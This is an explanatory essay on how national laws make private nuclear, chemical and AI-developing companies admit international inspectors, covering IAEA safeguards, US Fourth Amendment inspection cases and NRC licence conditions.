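# How national law makes private companies admit international inspectors: nuclear plants, chemical plants and AI developers

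## Why an international inspector needs a national law to enter a private plant

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Suppose an inspector arrives at a privately owned factory that makes rotor tubes for gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, and the manager does not want to let the inspector in. The company has signed no agreement with the IAEA, and the inspector has no police powers. In nearly every country, only a national government official can order the company to open the gate, and the official needs a national law to do so. Such laws exist for nuclear and chemical plants, and legislators in Europe and the United States have recently begun to write access rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

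### What the state owes and what the company owes

The IAEA follows a state's nuclear activities through declarations, measurements and inspections, which are together called safeguards. Their usual legal basis is a safeguards agreement, a treaty between the IAEA and a state that sets out what the state declares and what the inspectors may inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive agreement. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state then accepts safeguards on all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. These terms apply regardless of ownership, so they cover a fuel plant owned by shareholders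 as well as a government laboratory.

The duties in a safeguards agreement fall on the state. The parties are the IAEA, the state and, in some cases, a regional organisation. In the standard text, the state promises to "take the necessary steps" so that inspectors can do their work, and it chooses those steps. An owner who refuses to admit inspectors may therefore put the state in breach of its promise without breaking any rule. The standard text also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, so the state cannot count on persuading the owner when inspectors arrive and needs the power to compel access beforehand.

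The gap between the two duties widened in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a network of undeclared nuclear installations, some of them at the Tuwaitha research centre, near a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. One result was the Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA that widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, likens the change to turning accountants into detectives. Under the older agreements, inspectors follow nuclear material, and the state usually already supervises the people who hold it. The Protocol also makes the state declare workshops that build centrifuge parts and certain research, neither of which need involve nuclear material. It gives the IAEA complementary access, meaning visits beyond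 the routine inspection of declared nuclear material.

The rotor-tube factory is such a place, and its owner may never have needed a nuclear licence. The drafters allowed for a state that cannot provide access to such a factory, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. A government whose constitution prevents access can fairly rely on those words, though this would be harder for one whose parliament has just not passed a law.

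### How a treaty duty reaches a company

Implementing legislation is national law that makes a treaty duty binding on people and companies within a state. How much a state needs depends partly on its constitution. The *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues, 2010), an IAEA drafting manual, distinguishes two approaches. Under "transformation", the state writes national rules to carry out the treaty, and officials and courts apply those rules, using the treaty only to interpret them. Under "incorporation", the treaty itself becomes national law, either automatically or through a separate act for each treaty, and officials and courts can apply it directly. Some states mix the two and apply a treaty directly only where its provisions are "self-executing", meaning that a court can enforce them without further legislation.

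Incorporating a treaty into national law is mostly not enough by itself to get inspectors into a private plant. A clause requiring the state to take the necessary steps gives a judge very little to enforce against a factory owner, because it does not mention the owner, set a penalty or specify which official may do what. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) advises states to consider writing specific regulations even where treaties automatically become national law.

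Four legal devices recur in the laws that do the job:

- A licence condition makes the admission of inspectors part of the price of permission to operate, so a company that refuses puts its licence at risk.
- Under consent backed by a warrant, officials first ask the owner, and if the owner refuses they go to a judge for an administrative warrant, an order for a regulatory inspection that needs no suspicion of crime.
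- A statutory right of entry with penalties gives the inspector a legal right to go in and makes it an offence to obstruct the visit.
- Direct authority of a supranational inspector means that several states have handed the power to a common institution, whose inspectors can then make demands of companies without a national statute in between.

A country may need to use several of these at once, because a licence condition applies only to companies that need a licence.

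### What the IAEA advises states to write

The handbook contains model articles with blanks for the names of the state and its regulator. The model law gives the IAEA the right to apply safeguards as the state's agreements provide. It also requires any person, including a private company, whose activities fall under the safeguards agreement or a protocol to allow the national authority and the IAEA's designated inspectors to carry out the measures that either body considers necessary or appropriate for meeting the state's undertakings. This clause is strong because the inspecting body decides what is necessary and the owner has no say. Companies licensed to handle nuclear material have ten further duties, which include keeping records, taking inventories, handing over design information, reporting losses without delay and letting IAEA officials inspect "without hindrance".

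The model law gives the regulator's own inspectors access at any time to all parts of the premises where regulated activities take place, but gives IAEA inspectors access only to what the safeguards agreement and its protocols cover.

The sanctions come from the general enforcement chapter of the same model law. The regulator can suspend or revoke a licence, or impose a fine, and a court can fine or imprison a person who breaks the law intentionally and with a criminal motive. Each state sets the size of the fines and the length of the prison terms. Stoiber and colleagues remark that losing a licence can hurt more than a fine, because it stops the business. The safeguards chapter has no procedure for dealing with an owner who refuses entry, and it mentions neither a warrant nor the police. Each country has to supply that procedure from its own law, within its constitutional limits on searches.

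The IAEA's 2018 guide puts general duties in the statute and technical detail in regulations, which a government can amend more easily. Licences set the requirements specific to each company, and the guide calls the authorisation process an essential tool "to compel licensees". But the guide notes that licences cannot reach firms and laboratories that handle no nuclear material yet fall under the Additional Protocol, so regulations must cover them.

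Under the guide's model regulation, a company that makes the listed kinds of equipment, such as the centrifuge parts in the opening example, must describe the scale of its operations to the national safeguards authority and update the description by 31 January each year. The article on inspections requires "the licensee or any other person or entity subject to this Regulation" to allow and assist IAEA inspectors, who may examine records, take measurements, install seals and collect environmental samples, such as swabs that can reveal traces of nuclear work. This duty takes effect when the national authority notifies the company, so even in the IAEA's own model, the order to admit inspectors comes from the national government.

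None of this advice is binding. The IAEA states that its guides have no legal status, and the handbook is written for countries to adapt to their own legal systems. But under the detailed arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement, a state sends the IAEA information on its safeguards laws and on the powers of its national authority, and the IAEA takes that authority's powers and independence into account when it plans its checks. A law that gives the authority few powers or little independence can therefore affect those checks even in a country where no owner has ever refused entry.

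The IAEA suggests that a state drafting a nuclear law consider including provisions for the Additional Protocol even if it has not yet joined, so that it doesn't have to amend the law later. Amending a law is slow, and a state that ratifies the protocol before legislating may be obliged to give inspectors access before it has the legal power to do so.

### Industrial secrets and the American offer of 1967

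Private ownership also raised concerns about trade secrets. An inspector who has read a plant's design information and measures what goes in and out learns a good deal about how well the process works. A government that owns the plant can weigh the risk of revealing this information against what it gains from the treaty. When a company owns the plant, it bears that risk while the state gets the benefit.

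Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) recounts how, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, a number of countries without nuclear weapons complained of discrimination, because their nuclear industries would face intrusive IAEA surveillance and those of the nuclear-armed states would not. The difference could also affect commercial competition, since firms in the inspected countries would risk exposing trade secrets and their competitors in the nuclear-armed states would not.

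In 1967, about a year before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He said it would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, public and private, except those with direct national security significance. In practice, the IAEA has inspected very little in the nuclear-armed states, mainly because inspections cost money and add little assurance about a country that already has nuclear weapons.

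A president can promise other countries access to private plants, but the owners must still be under some legal duty to let inspectors in, even when the promise is voluntary. In the U.S. Code chapter *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress describes American acceptance of the Protocol as "completely voluntary" but still legislates for access.

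The argument returned in the 1990s, with commercial secrets openly at issue. Hirsch relates that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, all with large civilian nuclear programmes, resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft Additional Protocol, objecting that it would not apply to the United States. The deadlock broke when President Bill Clinton promised to apply the new measures in America as fully as the country's treaty status allowed. Manufacturers without nuclear material also had reason to worry, because they could have to disclose confidential business information and bear a burden of reporting and visits that competitors in countries outside the Protocol would avoid.

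Managed access protects secrets during a visit through agreed limits, such as covering equipment or switching off computers, that still let the inspectors reach their conclusion. A state may also turn down a proposed inspector within three months without giving a reason. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets under a strict system that its Board reviews.

All of these protections belong to the state. Only the state can request managed access or reject an inspector, so a company that wants its machines covered has to persuade its own government to ask. The national law that compels the company to admit inspectors is therefore also the natural place to give it some claim to protection once they are inside. A law that only compelled access would be hard to pass if the industry had allies in parliament.

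The companies that train the most capable AI models, which several recent laws call frontier developers, are mostly private, and they guard their models at least as closely as a centrifuge maker guards its rotors. If states agreed to have those models tested by evaluators acting for another state or for an intergovernmental body, the agreement would bind only the states, and a developer could still turn the evaluators away.

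The nuclear precedents are useful to drafters of an AI law, but one of their protections for companies carries over badly. A nuclear inspector can let a plant cover its machines and turn off its screens, because the inspector is checking for undeclared nuclear material or activity. An AI evaluator is examining the model itself. A developer might withhold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but the test cannot work if the developer also hides the model's behaviour. A national law would have to require private AI developers to admit evaluators, and set the terms of access and the consequences of refusal.

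## What the US Constitution allows when the government inspects a business

A US law that requires a company to admit inspectors must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and a treaty cannot relax that requirement. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, 1992), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, explains that the president and the Senate cannot promise another country something that the Constitution forbids the whole government to do. An owner who objects to an inspection can therefore challenge its constitutionality in a US court, even if a treaty requires the inspection.

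The first part of the Fourth Amendment gives people a right to be secure in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The second part lets a judge issue a warrant, a written order permitting a search, only for "probable cause" supported by oath, and the warrant must describe the place and the things sought. Neither part mentions companies or inspectors, so the Supreme Court has had to work out how both apply to routine inspections, such as a check of a building's wiring, when the official suspects nobody of a crime.

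Some official visits involve no search. An inspector without a warrant may look at whatever a customer could see from the public part of a shop, and Stockton adds that officials may fly over an open industrial site, at least if their sensing equipment is fairly simple. The constitutional limits begin when an inspector enters an area reserved for staff.

### City inspectors and the warrant rule

American cities inspected buildings for health and safety without warrants for more than 150 years. As late as 1959, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Frank v. Maryland* to uphold the conviction of a homeowner who had turned away a health inspector without a warrant. The Court abandoned that position in two cases decided on 5 June 1967.

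Camara v. Municipal Court began in November 1963, when a San Francisco housing inspector came to an apartment building for a routine annual inspection. The manager told him that the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in the rear of his premises, which the inspector said the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused to let him in without a warrant, and refused twice more when inspectors came back. The city charged him with refusing a lawful inspection, an offence punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both.

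The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that Camara had a right to insist on a warrant before San Francisco's inspectors entered his rooms. Without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the city's rules require inspecting the rooms, how far the inspector may go, or whether anyone has authorised the visit. Camara could test those things only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. A judge could settle them beforehand without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the whole district.

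Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his own apartment broke the code. That standard would have ended routine inspection, because the city chose areas to inspect by their general condition and knew little about individual buildings. The Court sided with the city. It weighed the need for the search against the intrusion, and noted that the public had long accepted such programmes, that nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, and that the inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. It concluded that probable cause exists if a building meets reasonable standards that a legislature or agency has set for choosing what to inspect. These standards can be based on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the state of the neighbourhood. By contrast, police looking for stolen goods could not search a whole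 city.

The other case extended the rule to business. During a routine citywide inspection, a Seattle fire inspector asked to enter a locked commercial warehouse, and the owner, See, refused. A court convicted him and imposed a suspended $100 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), comparing inspections to administrative subpoenas, the written demands agencies use to obtain company records. An agency can issue a subpoena on its own authority, but the company may ask a court to review it before facing any penalty. The Court saw no reason to give a company less protection when an inspector wants to enter in person. It added two qualifications that matter for nuclear and chemical plants. The government may reasonably inspect business premises in many more situations than private homes, and the ruling did not question licensing programmes that require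 an inspection before a company starts operating or sells a product.

Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, thought the new warrants would come from the "rubber stamp of a willing magistrate" and predicted that owners would start to refuse inspections. He noted that San Francisco, where an ordinance obliged householders to admit inspectors, had fewer than ten refusals in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where the programme was voluntary, householders refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits, about one in six. These figures only partly support his prediction, because Portland's inspectors depended on householders' goodwill, while an inspector under the new rule could return with a warrant. But they do suggest that consent depends considerably on what people think will happen if they refuse.

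### Licensed trades and a plumbing firm in Idaho

The Court soon recognised trades in which officials might inspect without a warrant. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom and took bottles after the company's president refused to open it. The Court said that Congress had wide power to design inspections for the liquor trade, which officials had long supervised. But Congress had chosen to fine owners who refused entry and had not authorised force, so the agents had acted unlawfully. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a pawnbroker with a federal licence to sell sporting guns opened his storeroom after an agent showed him the statute that allowed the inspection, and the agent found two sawn-off rifles. The Court upheld the search. It thought that inspections would deter illegal gun sales only if they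 were frequent and unannounced, and that a dealer who takes out a licence knows that his business will be inspected.

These decisions encouraged the Department of Labor to claim a much broader power to inspect. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let its inspectors enter almost any workplace and did not mention warrants. On 11 September 1975, an inspector came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. Nobody had, and the firm had simply come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant, and because the inspector had none, he kept him out of the staff area. Three months later the department obtained a court order, but Barlow refused to obey it.

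The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, five to three, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, noted that British customs officers had searched colonial merchants' premises at will, and he found it implausible that the Fourth Amendment did not protect businesses. He treated liquor and firearms as exceptions because the government had long supervised those trades closely, so anyone who entered them had in effect accepted inspection. The department replied that federal law had long regulated wages and hours at firms with government contracts, which put all businesses in interstate commerce on notice of federal supervision. The Court refused to infer consent so broadly, because few businesses can avoid affecting interstate commerce.

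The government's better argument was that inspectors would lose the element of surprise, because an owner who turns an inspector away can clean up violations before the inspector returns with a warrant. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant ex parte, meaning without hearing the owner, so the inspector can come back unannounced. It also pointed out that the department's own regulations already required inspectors to report a refusal to their superiors, who would seek a court order if necessary. The department had therefore accepted some delay voluntarily. Ex parte warrants would also suit unannounced IAEA inspections, provided that officials prepare the papers early enough.

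The Court acknowledged that its ruling might lead more owners to refuse inspections, but it had no evidence of this. It also limited the ruling to workplace safety inspections. Whether another statute can authorize inspections without warrants depends on its privacy protections and enforcement needs.

### What a judge needs to see

The government can get an administrative warrant either by offering specific evidence of an existing violation or by showing that it chose the business under a reasonable plan with neutral criteria. The department could have obtained a warrant for Barlow's firm the second way if it had shown a judge that its selection process was neutral. The plan takes the place of the suspicion required in a criminal case. It stops an official from picking a company out of spite, and a judge can check it without knowing anything about conditions inside the business.

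A criminal search warrant requires a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. Choosing a site at random cannot establish that probability. A criminal warrant lets the police look for evidence to convict someone, while an administrative warrant lets an agency check compliance with a set of rules, so its terms should be correspondingly narrow. According to the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, a warrant for an international inspection would specify the type and purpose of the inspection, the place, the areas and documents open to inspectors, the start and finish times, and the names of those attending.

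The statement also shows when an administrative warrant might not be enough. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, would choose declared plants by neutral and objective criteria. The Justice Department expected most owners to consent and thought an administrative warrant would be enough for the rest. The harder case was an undeclared plant that another country accused of making weapons. It probably lay outside the regulated industry, so the government might need a criminal warrant, and the accusation might not contain enough evidence to get one.

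The law makes it easiest to enter the plants that are least suspect, which is awkward for any treaty that provides for visits on suspicion. The specific-evidence ground for an administrative warrant reduces this problem, since it requires some evidence of a violation but less than a criminal court would require. It cannot solve the problem when a foreign government won't reveal the basis for its claims. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, went further and argued that visits on suspicion could not satisfy the Fourth Amendment in practice.

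### Mines, junkyards and hotel registers

After *Barlow's* the Court added two trades to those that officials could inspect without a warrant. The first was mining, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which began when the president of a Wisconsin stone company refused to let federal inspectors into its quarry. Federal law required inspectors to visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. The Court upheld the law because mining was among the most dangerous industries in the country and owners knew from the schedule what to expect. The law also did not allow inspectors to force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, which gave the owner a hearing.

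*New York v. Burger* (1987) went further. Police officers asked Burger, the owner of a Brooklyn junkyard, for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen goods. Burger argued that the state was using a regulatory inspection to look for crime. The Court disagreed, accepting that police officers could carry out the inspection and that a state could use both criminal law and regulation against car theft, since junkyards were a main market for stolen vehicles.

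*Burger* also set the test that courts still use. A warrantless inspection of a business in a closely regulated industry is reasonable if three conditions hold. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to further it. The inspection programme must also be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which means the law must make clear to the owner that inspections will happen, what they cover and how much discretion the inspector has.

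Los Angeles relied on this test to defend a hotel ordinance. Hotels had to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Refusing was punishable by six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued in 2003 and won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

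Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion assumed that the inspections served an administrative purpose but found that the ordinance gave owners no safe way to object to an unreasonable one, because an officer could arrest them on the spot for refusing. Even if the police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found no violation, its operator risked jail by refusing another search. The Court therefore required "precompliance review", a chance to have a neutral decision-maker consider the demand before any penalty applies.

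A hearing is required only if the owner objects to the inspection. An officer can issue a subpoena on a simple form without suspecting a violation, and an owner who thinks the demand is improper can ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. If the officer reasonably fears that the owner will alter the records in the meantime, the officer can guard them until the hearing. The Court cited a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 subpoena powers held by federal agencies. Officers can still make surprise inspections with an ex parte warrant.

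In 45 years the Court had found only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels. Hotels need licences, collect taxes and meet sanitary standards, but so do many other businesses, and nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed *Burger*, because it did not limit which hotels the police could search or how often.

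The reference to inherent risk changed the doctrine. In *Barlow's*, the Court had justified the exception mainly by history, reasoning that an owner who entered a trade with a long record of close supervision knew what to expect. After *Patel*, heavy regulation may not be enough unless the trade is also inherently dangerous. It remains open whether danger could make up for a short history, which matters for a trade as young as AI development. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the police only wanted to look through a guest register in the public part of a motel, a very small intrusion by a city with good reason to worry about smuggling and forced prostitution.

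*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, an analysis Little published on the day of the *Patel* ruling, read the decision as restricting the earlier doctrine. Lower courts have since ruled both ways. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a rule requiring electronic logs in lorries because trucking was a pervasively regulated industry. The appeals court in New Orleans was stricter in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), where Texas medical investigators had demanded a doctor's patient records and given his staff no time to object. It found a violation and refused to treat medicine as a whole as closely regulated. In a later dispute over massage establishments, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court found that *Patel* did not control, applied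 *Burger* and required no review before compliance. Lower courts have thus continued to add to the list of four closely regulated industries.

The safest statute would require inspectors to ask for consent first and get a warrant if the owner refuses, rather than rely on the exception. This procedure satisfies all of these cases. It delays an inspection by hours or days when an owner objects, which the Court has repeatedly considered a small burden.

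### Rights of entry and trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and a right of entry can count as property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six of the nine justices held that the regulation took property from the farm owners because it removed their right to keep the organisers out, even though the organisers could come only at certain hours.

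Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion excluded several kinds of entry from that reasoning, which would otherwise threaten every inspection law in the country. An isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is an entry that the law has traditionally allowed, such as a reasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The government may also require access in return for a benefit such as a licence, permit or registration, if the access is closely connected to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the risk the business creates. The opinion said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. The organisers' visits fitted none of these categories, because they were unrelated to any benefit the farms received or any danger the farms posed.

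Like the organisers, treaty inspectors come from outside the government, but their visits are easier to defend. An inspection under a valid warrant is a reasonable search, and a licensed business accepts inspection in exchange for its licence. A statute would probably be hard to defend if it gave an outside body a standing right to enter unlicensed factories whenever it wished, without a judge's approval or any connection to a permission the factory had sought.

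Trade secrets raise a separate claim, because an inspector can take valuable information without damaging the building. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, challenged a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose health and safety data that pesticide makers had submitted to register their products. The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, which its owner loses once others have the data. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what the law said about disclosure when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute promised to keep certain data confidential, so breaking that promise would be a taking. From 1978 the statute gave notice that data could be disclosed, so a company that still submitted its data had accepted the terms in return for permission to sell its products.

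Stockton concluded that, for arms control, Congress could amend existing regulatory laws to warn companies that their secrets might reach an international organisation, and could set up a procedure for paying those that lost something anyway. A warning suits a pesticide maker, which wants a registration and can be told the terms. The rotor-tube manufacturer of the opening example may want nothing from the government, so a warning offers it no bargain and compensation would matter more. But money is a poor substitute when nobody can say what a leaked process was worth, and an owner would usually rather keep the inspector away from the process.

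### When the inspector is not an American official

The Fourth Amendment limits the American government, so a private person who searches someone's desk without official encouragement does not violate it. Burrus Carnahan, a lawyer who studied chemical arms control, argued in 1991 that, for the same reason, the amendment did not apply to arms control inspections by an international organisation.

Louis Henkin, a scholar of constitutional and foreign relations law, had taken the opposite view in *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958). He argued that foreign or international officials whom Congress authorises to inspect in the United States come under the same constitutional limits as federal officers, because the government cannot give others authority it does not have. Stockton agrees and adds that the limits also apply because the federal government would itself be involved,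 from the first inspector's visa to the review of the last report. If an owner refused entry, the government would have to compel it in order to keep its promise.

That last point seems decisive, because Carnahan's comparison with a private searcher works only while the owner cooperates. An owner who cooperates has consented, so no warrant is needed under any theory. Once the owner refuses, whoever lets the inspectors in will be an American official or someone acting on an American order, so the inspectors' foreign nationality makes no difference to the owner's rights. In 1996 the Justice Department worked on the same assumption and planned for warrants that would name the OPCW's representatives alongside the federal officials.

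David Koplow, a law professor who wrote on treaty verification in 1988, pointed out that the national government has no constitutional rights and may open its own facilities to foreign inspectors as it pleases. A company, however, keeps its constitutional rights at a site it owns.

### Whether a nuclear plant is closely regulated

Nuclear power is not among the four industries the Supreme Court has recognised as closely regulated. By the Court's own reasoning, though, a nuclear plant has a stronger claim to that status than a junkyard. It cannot run without a federal licence, the government has supervised the industry closely since it began, and the business is inherently dangerous. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case on drug tests for railway staff, the Court compared those staff to workers with access to dangerous nuclear power facilities, because both can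 cause great loss of life before anyone notices that they are impaired.

Even in a closely regulated industry, an international inspection programme would have to be regular enough to replace a warrant, and the IAEA has inspected very little in the United States. Stockton raised the same objection to the 1991 draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not say how often routine inspections would take place, and recommended fixing their frequency and scope in the text. The exception for closely regulated industries would also do little to justify inspecting the rotor-tube factory without a warrant, because the factory presents no particular danger to its neighbours and its owner could reasonably say that no history of inspection put the firm on notice.

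For the plant itself, a simpler route is to make inspection a condition of the licence. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a contractor gave up his privacy in his accounts when he agreed to let the government inspect them in order to win its business. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Geophysical Corp. of Alaska*. To get permits to explore for minerals offshore, the company had to give its data to the Interior Department, which could later publish them. The court found no taking, because the condition was rationally related to the benefit the company received.

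However, the government cannot demand just anything in exchange. In *Parks v. Watson*, a city offered to sell a developer some public land if he gave the city his geothermal wells. The court held that the city could not demand the wells because they had nothing to do with the purpose of the sale, even though the city had no duty to sell him the land.

After what he calls an exhaustive search, Stockton found no decision on whether a federal licensing scheme may require a whole category of private businesses to give up Fourth Amendment rights, as opposed to a single contractor who negotiates a deal. He thought courts would probably uphold such a condition if it was rationally related to the government's interest, and he recommended requiring it of contractors and licensees whose work involves national security. A duty to let inspectors account for nuclear material easily meets this standard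 when the company is licensed to hold that material. A condition that opened the company's unrelated laboratories to inspectors would be much harder to justify.

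## US nuclear plants: inspection as a condition of the licence

American law makes private nuclear plants admit IAEA inspectors as a condition of the licences they need to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses civil nuclear plants under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company that runs a power reactor or makes reactor fuel must follow the NRC's rules, which since 1980 have included a duty to cooperate with the IAEA.

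### The voluntary offer

This duty rests on a treaty, the safeguards agreement that grew out of President Johnson's 1967 promise. It is usually called the "voluntary offer" because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-armed states to accept safeguards. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the agreement dates from 18 November 1977 and took effect on 9 December 1980, after the Senate had consented. Hanks (2014), an NRC safeguards specialist, explains in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* that the agreement gives the IAEA the right, but not the obligation, to apply safeguards in American plants.

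Before then, the IAEA had inspected several American research reactors and two power stations, one of them at Rowe, Massachusetts, under agreements of 1962 and 1964. In 1967 it made its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, where inspectors checked spent fuel from Rowe. The United States used these early visits mainly to train inspectors and try out new methods.

Under the voluntary offer, the government gives the IAEA a list of plants it may choose to inspect, called the Eligible Facilities List. According to NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the NRC nominates a plant when a company applies for a licence to build it, and federal agencies check whether the plant has direct national security significance. If it does not, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress, which has 60 days to review it, and then to the IAEA. The procedure has no step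 at which the owner can decline. The NRC's part of the list, *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), is 43 pages long and begins with a reactor in Arkansas run by Entergy Operations.

### From selection to inspection

The companies' duties are in Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 75). The NRC proposed these rules in May 1978 and issued them in July 1980, so the government already had power over its licensees when its duties under the agreement began a few months later.

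The current text of Part 75, eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, covers anyone who holds an NRC licence, certificate or construction permit, has applied to build a nuclear facility or receive nuclear material, or possesses nuclear material that the NRC regulates. Some American states license smaller quantities themselves under agreements with the NRC, and Part 75 covers their licensees too.

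The IAEA chooses which plants on the list to inspect. It usually selects plants that trade internationally, plants where it can improve methods it will use in other countries, or plants that the US government has asked it to inspect. After discussions between the two sides, the NRC notifies the company of the selection in writing, and the notice remains in force until the NRC withdraws it.

The United States must send the IAEA the plant's design information within 45 days of selection, so the company has to supply it quickly. The company provides a site map and fills in an IAEA questionnaire on the plant's purpose and capacity, its layout, the route nuclear material takes through it and the methods of accounting for that material. If it later plans a modification of a type described in its licence, it must normally tell the NRC at least 180 days before work starts.

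The company then reports its opening stock of nuclear material, each shipment by the end of the next working day, and each receipt within ten days. It must telephone the NRC immediately if it loses more material than its licence allows. All of these reports go to the NRC, which passes the information to the IAEA.

The US government and the IAEA negotiate a "facility attachment", a document that sets out how safeguards will work at a particular plant, including where inspectors will measure material. The company may help develop it and comment on drafts, but it is not a party. The NRC then amends the plant's licence to carry out the attachment, which makes the arrangement between the United States and the IAEA binding on the company. If the company does not agree to the amendment, the NRC can impose it by order.

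During an inspection, the company must let the IAEA examine its records, watch it measure nuclear material, check its instruments and obtain duplicate samples. It must also let inspectors install their own measuring and surveillance equipment and put seals on containers. If the inspectors ask, the company must ship samples to an address they specify.

These rules apply only to an "NRC-approved" inspection. The IAEA notifies the State Department, and the NRC then tells the company in writing as soon as it can. If the visit would unduly interfere with the plant's work, or key staff are away, the company should tell the NRC at once. Otherwise, inspectors "should not be delayed or otherwise impeded".

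The company must recognise anyone with IAEA credentials whom the NRC has authorised to inspect on the dates of the visit. If the NRC has not confirmed a visitor's credentials, the company must keep the visitor out and telephone the NRC within an hour. The NRC therefore controls entry even after an inspector arrives. This protects the company from impostors, but it also means that an unannounced inspection works only if the NRC answers promptly.

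An NRC employee must stay with the inspectors throughout, and the company may send its own staff as well. Hanks noted that the NRC escort becomes very difficult to provide during the yearly check of a plant's whole stock, when five or more inspectors may be doing different jobs at once. He suggested that the NRC and the IAEA share inspectors and equipment. The IAEA pays for extra measurements and samples that its inspectors request, and for other extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to them beforehand.

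### How the rules protect business secrets

Part 75 gives a company three formal opportunities to ask the government to protect its secrets. The first is the design questionnaire, where the company may identify a commercially sensitive step in its process and propose a special accounting area around it, so that the IAEA can account for the material without learning how the step works. The company must also tell the NRC which parts of the plant would need managed access if inspectors came.

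When a company submits information to the NRC, it may ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. The company must identify the document and give full reasons when it submits the information, and an ordinary request to keep the document from the public is not enough. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. If the NRC agrees, the document stays at a place the NRC chooses, where the IAEA can still read it. The NRC may also withhold certain information from the IAEA entirely if the safeguards agreements allow this.

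The last protection applies during the visit, when the agreement allows limits on access to any process or information that the US government considers sensitive, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. The company must then make a reasonable effort to let inspectors get the data they need another way. The company can ask for protection at every stage, but the government decides, so a company that disagrees with the NRC about the value of a secret has little protection under these rules.

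### What the NRC can do if a company refuses

If a fuel manufacturer selected for inspection turns the inspectors away, the NRC can order it to comply under Part 75, ask a court for an injunction or seek a civil penalty. It can also modify, suspend or revoke an NRC licence. Wilfully refusing an inspection under the safeguards agreement can also be a crime, but the criminal penalties do not cover duties that come from the Additional Protocol. The NRC cannot revoke a licence issued by a state, so it has to rely on orders and the courts against state-licensed companies.

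Part 75 has no warrant procedure and does not authorise inspectors to force their way in. It hardly needs either, because a company cannot lawfully run the plant without a licence. An owner who keeps inspectors out for a week puts the plant's income at risk, whereas Barlow's plumbing firm could refuse an inspector and carry on trading. The duty to admit inspectors is also closely connected to the licence, which courts look for in such conditions.

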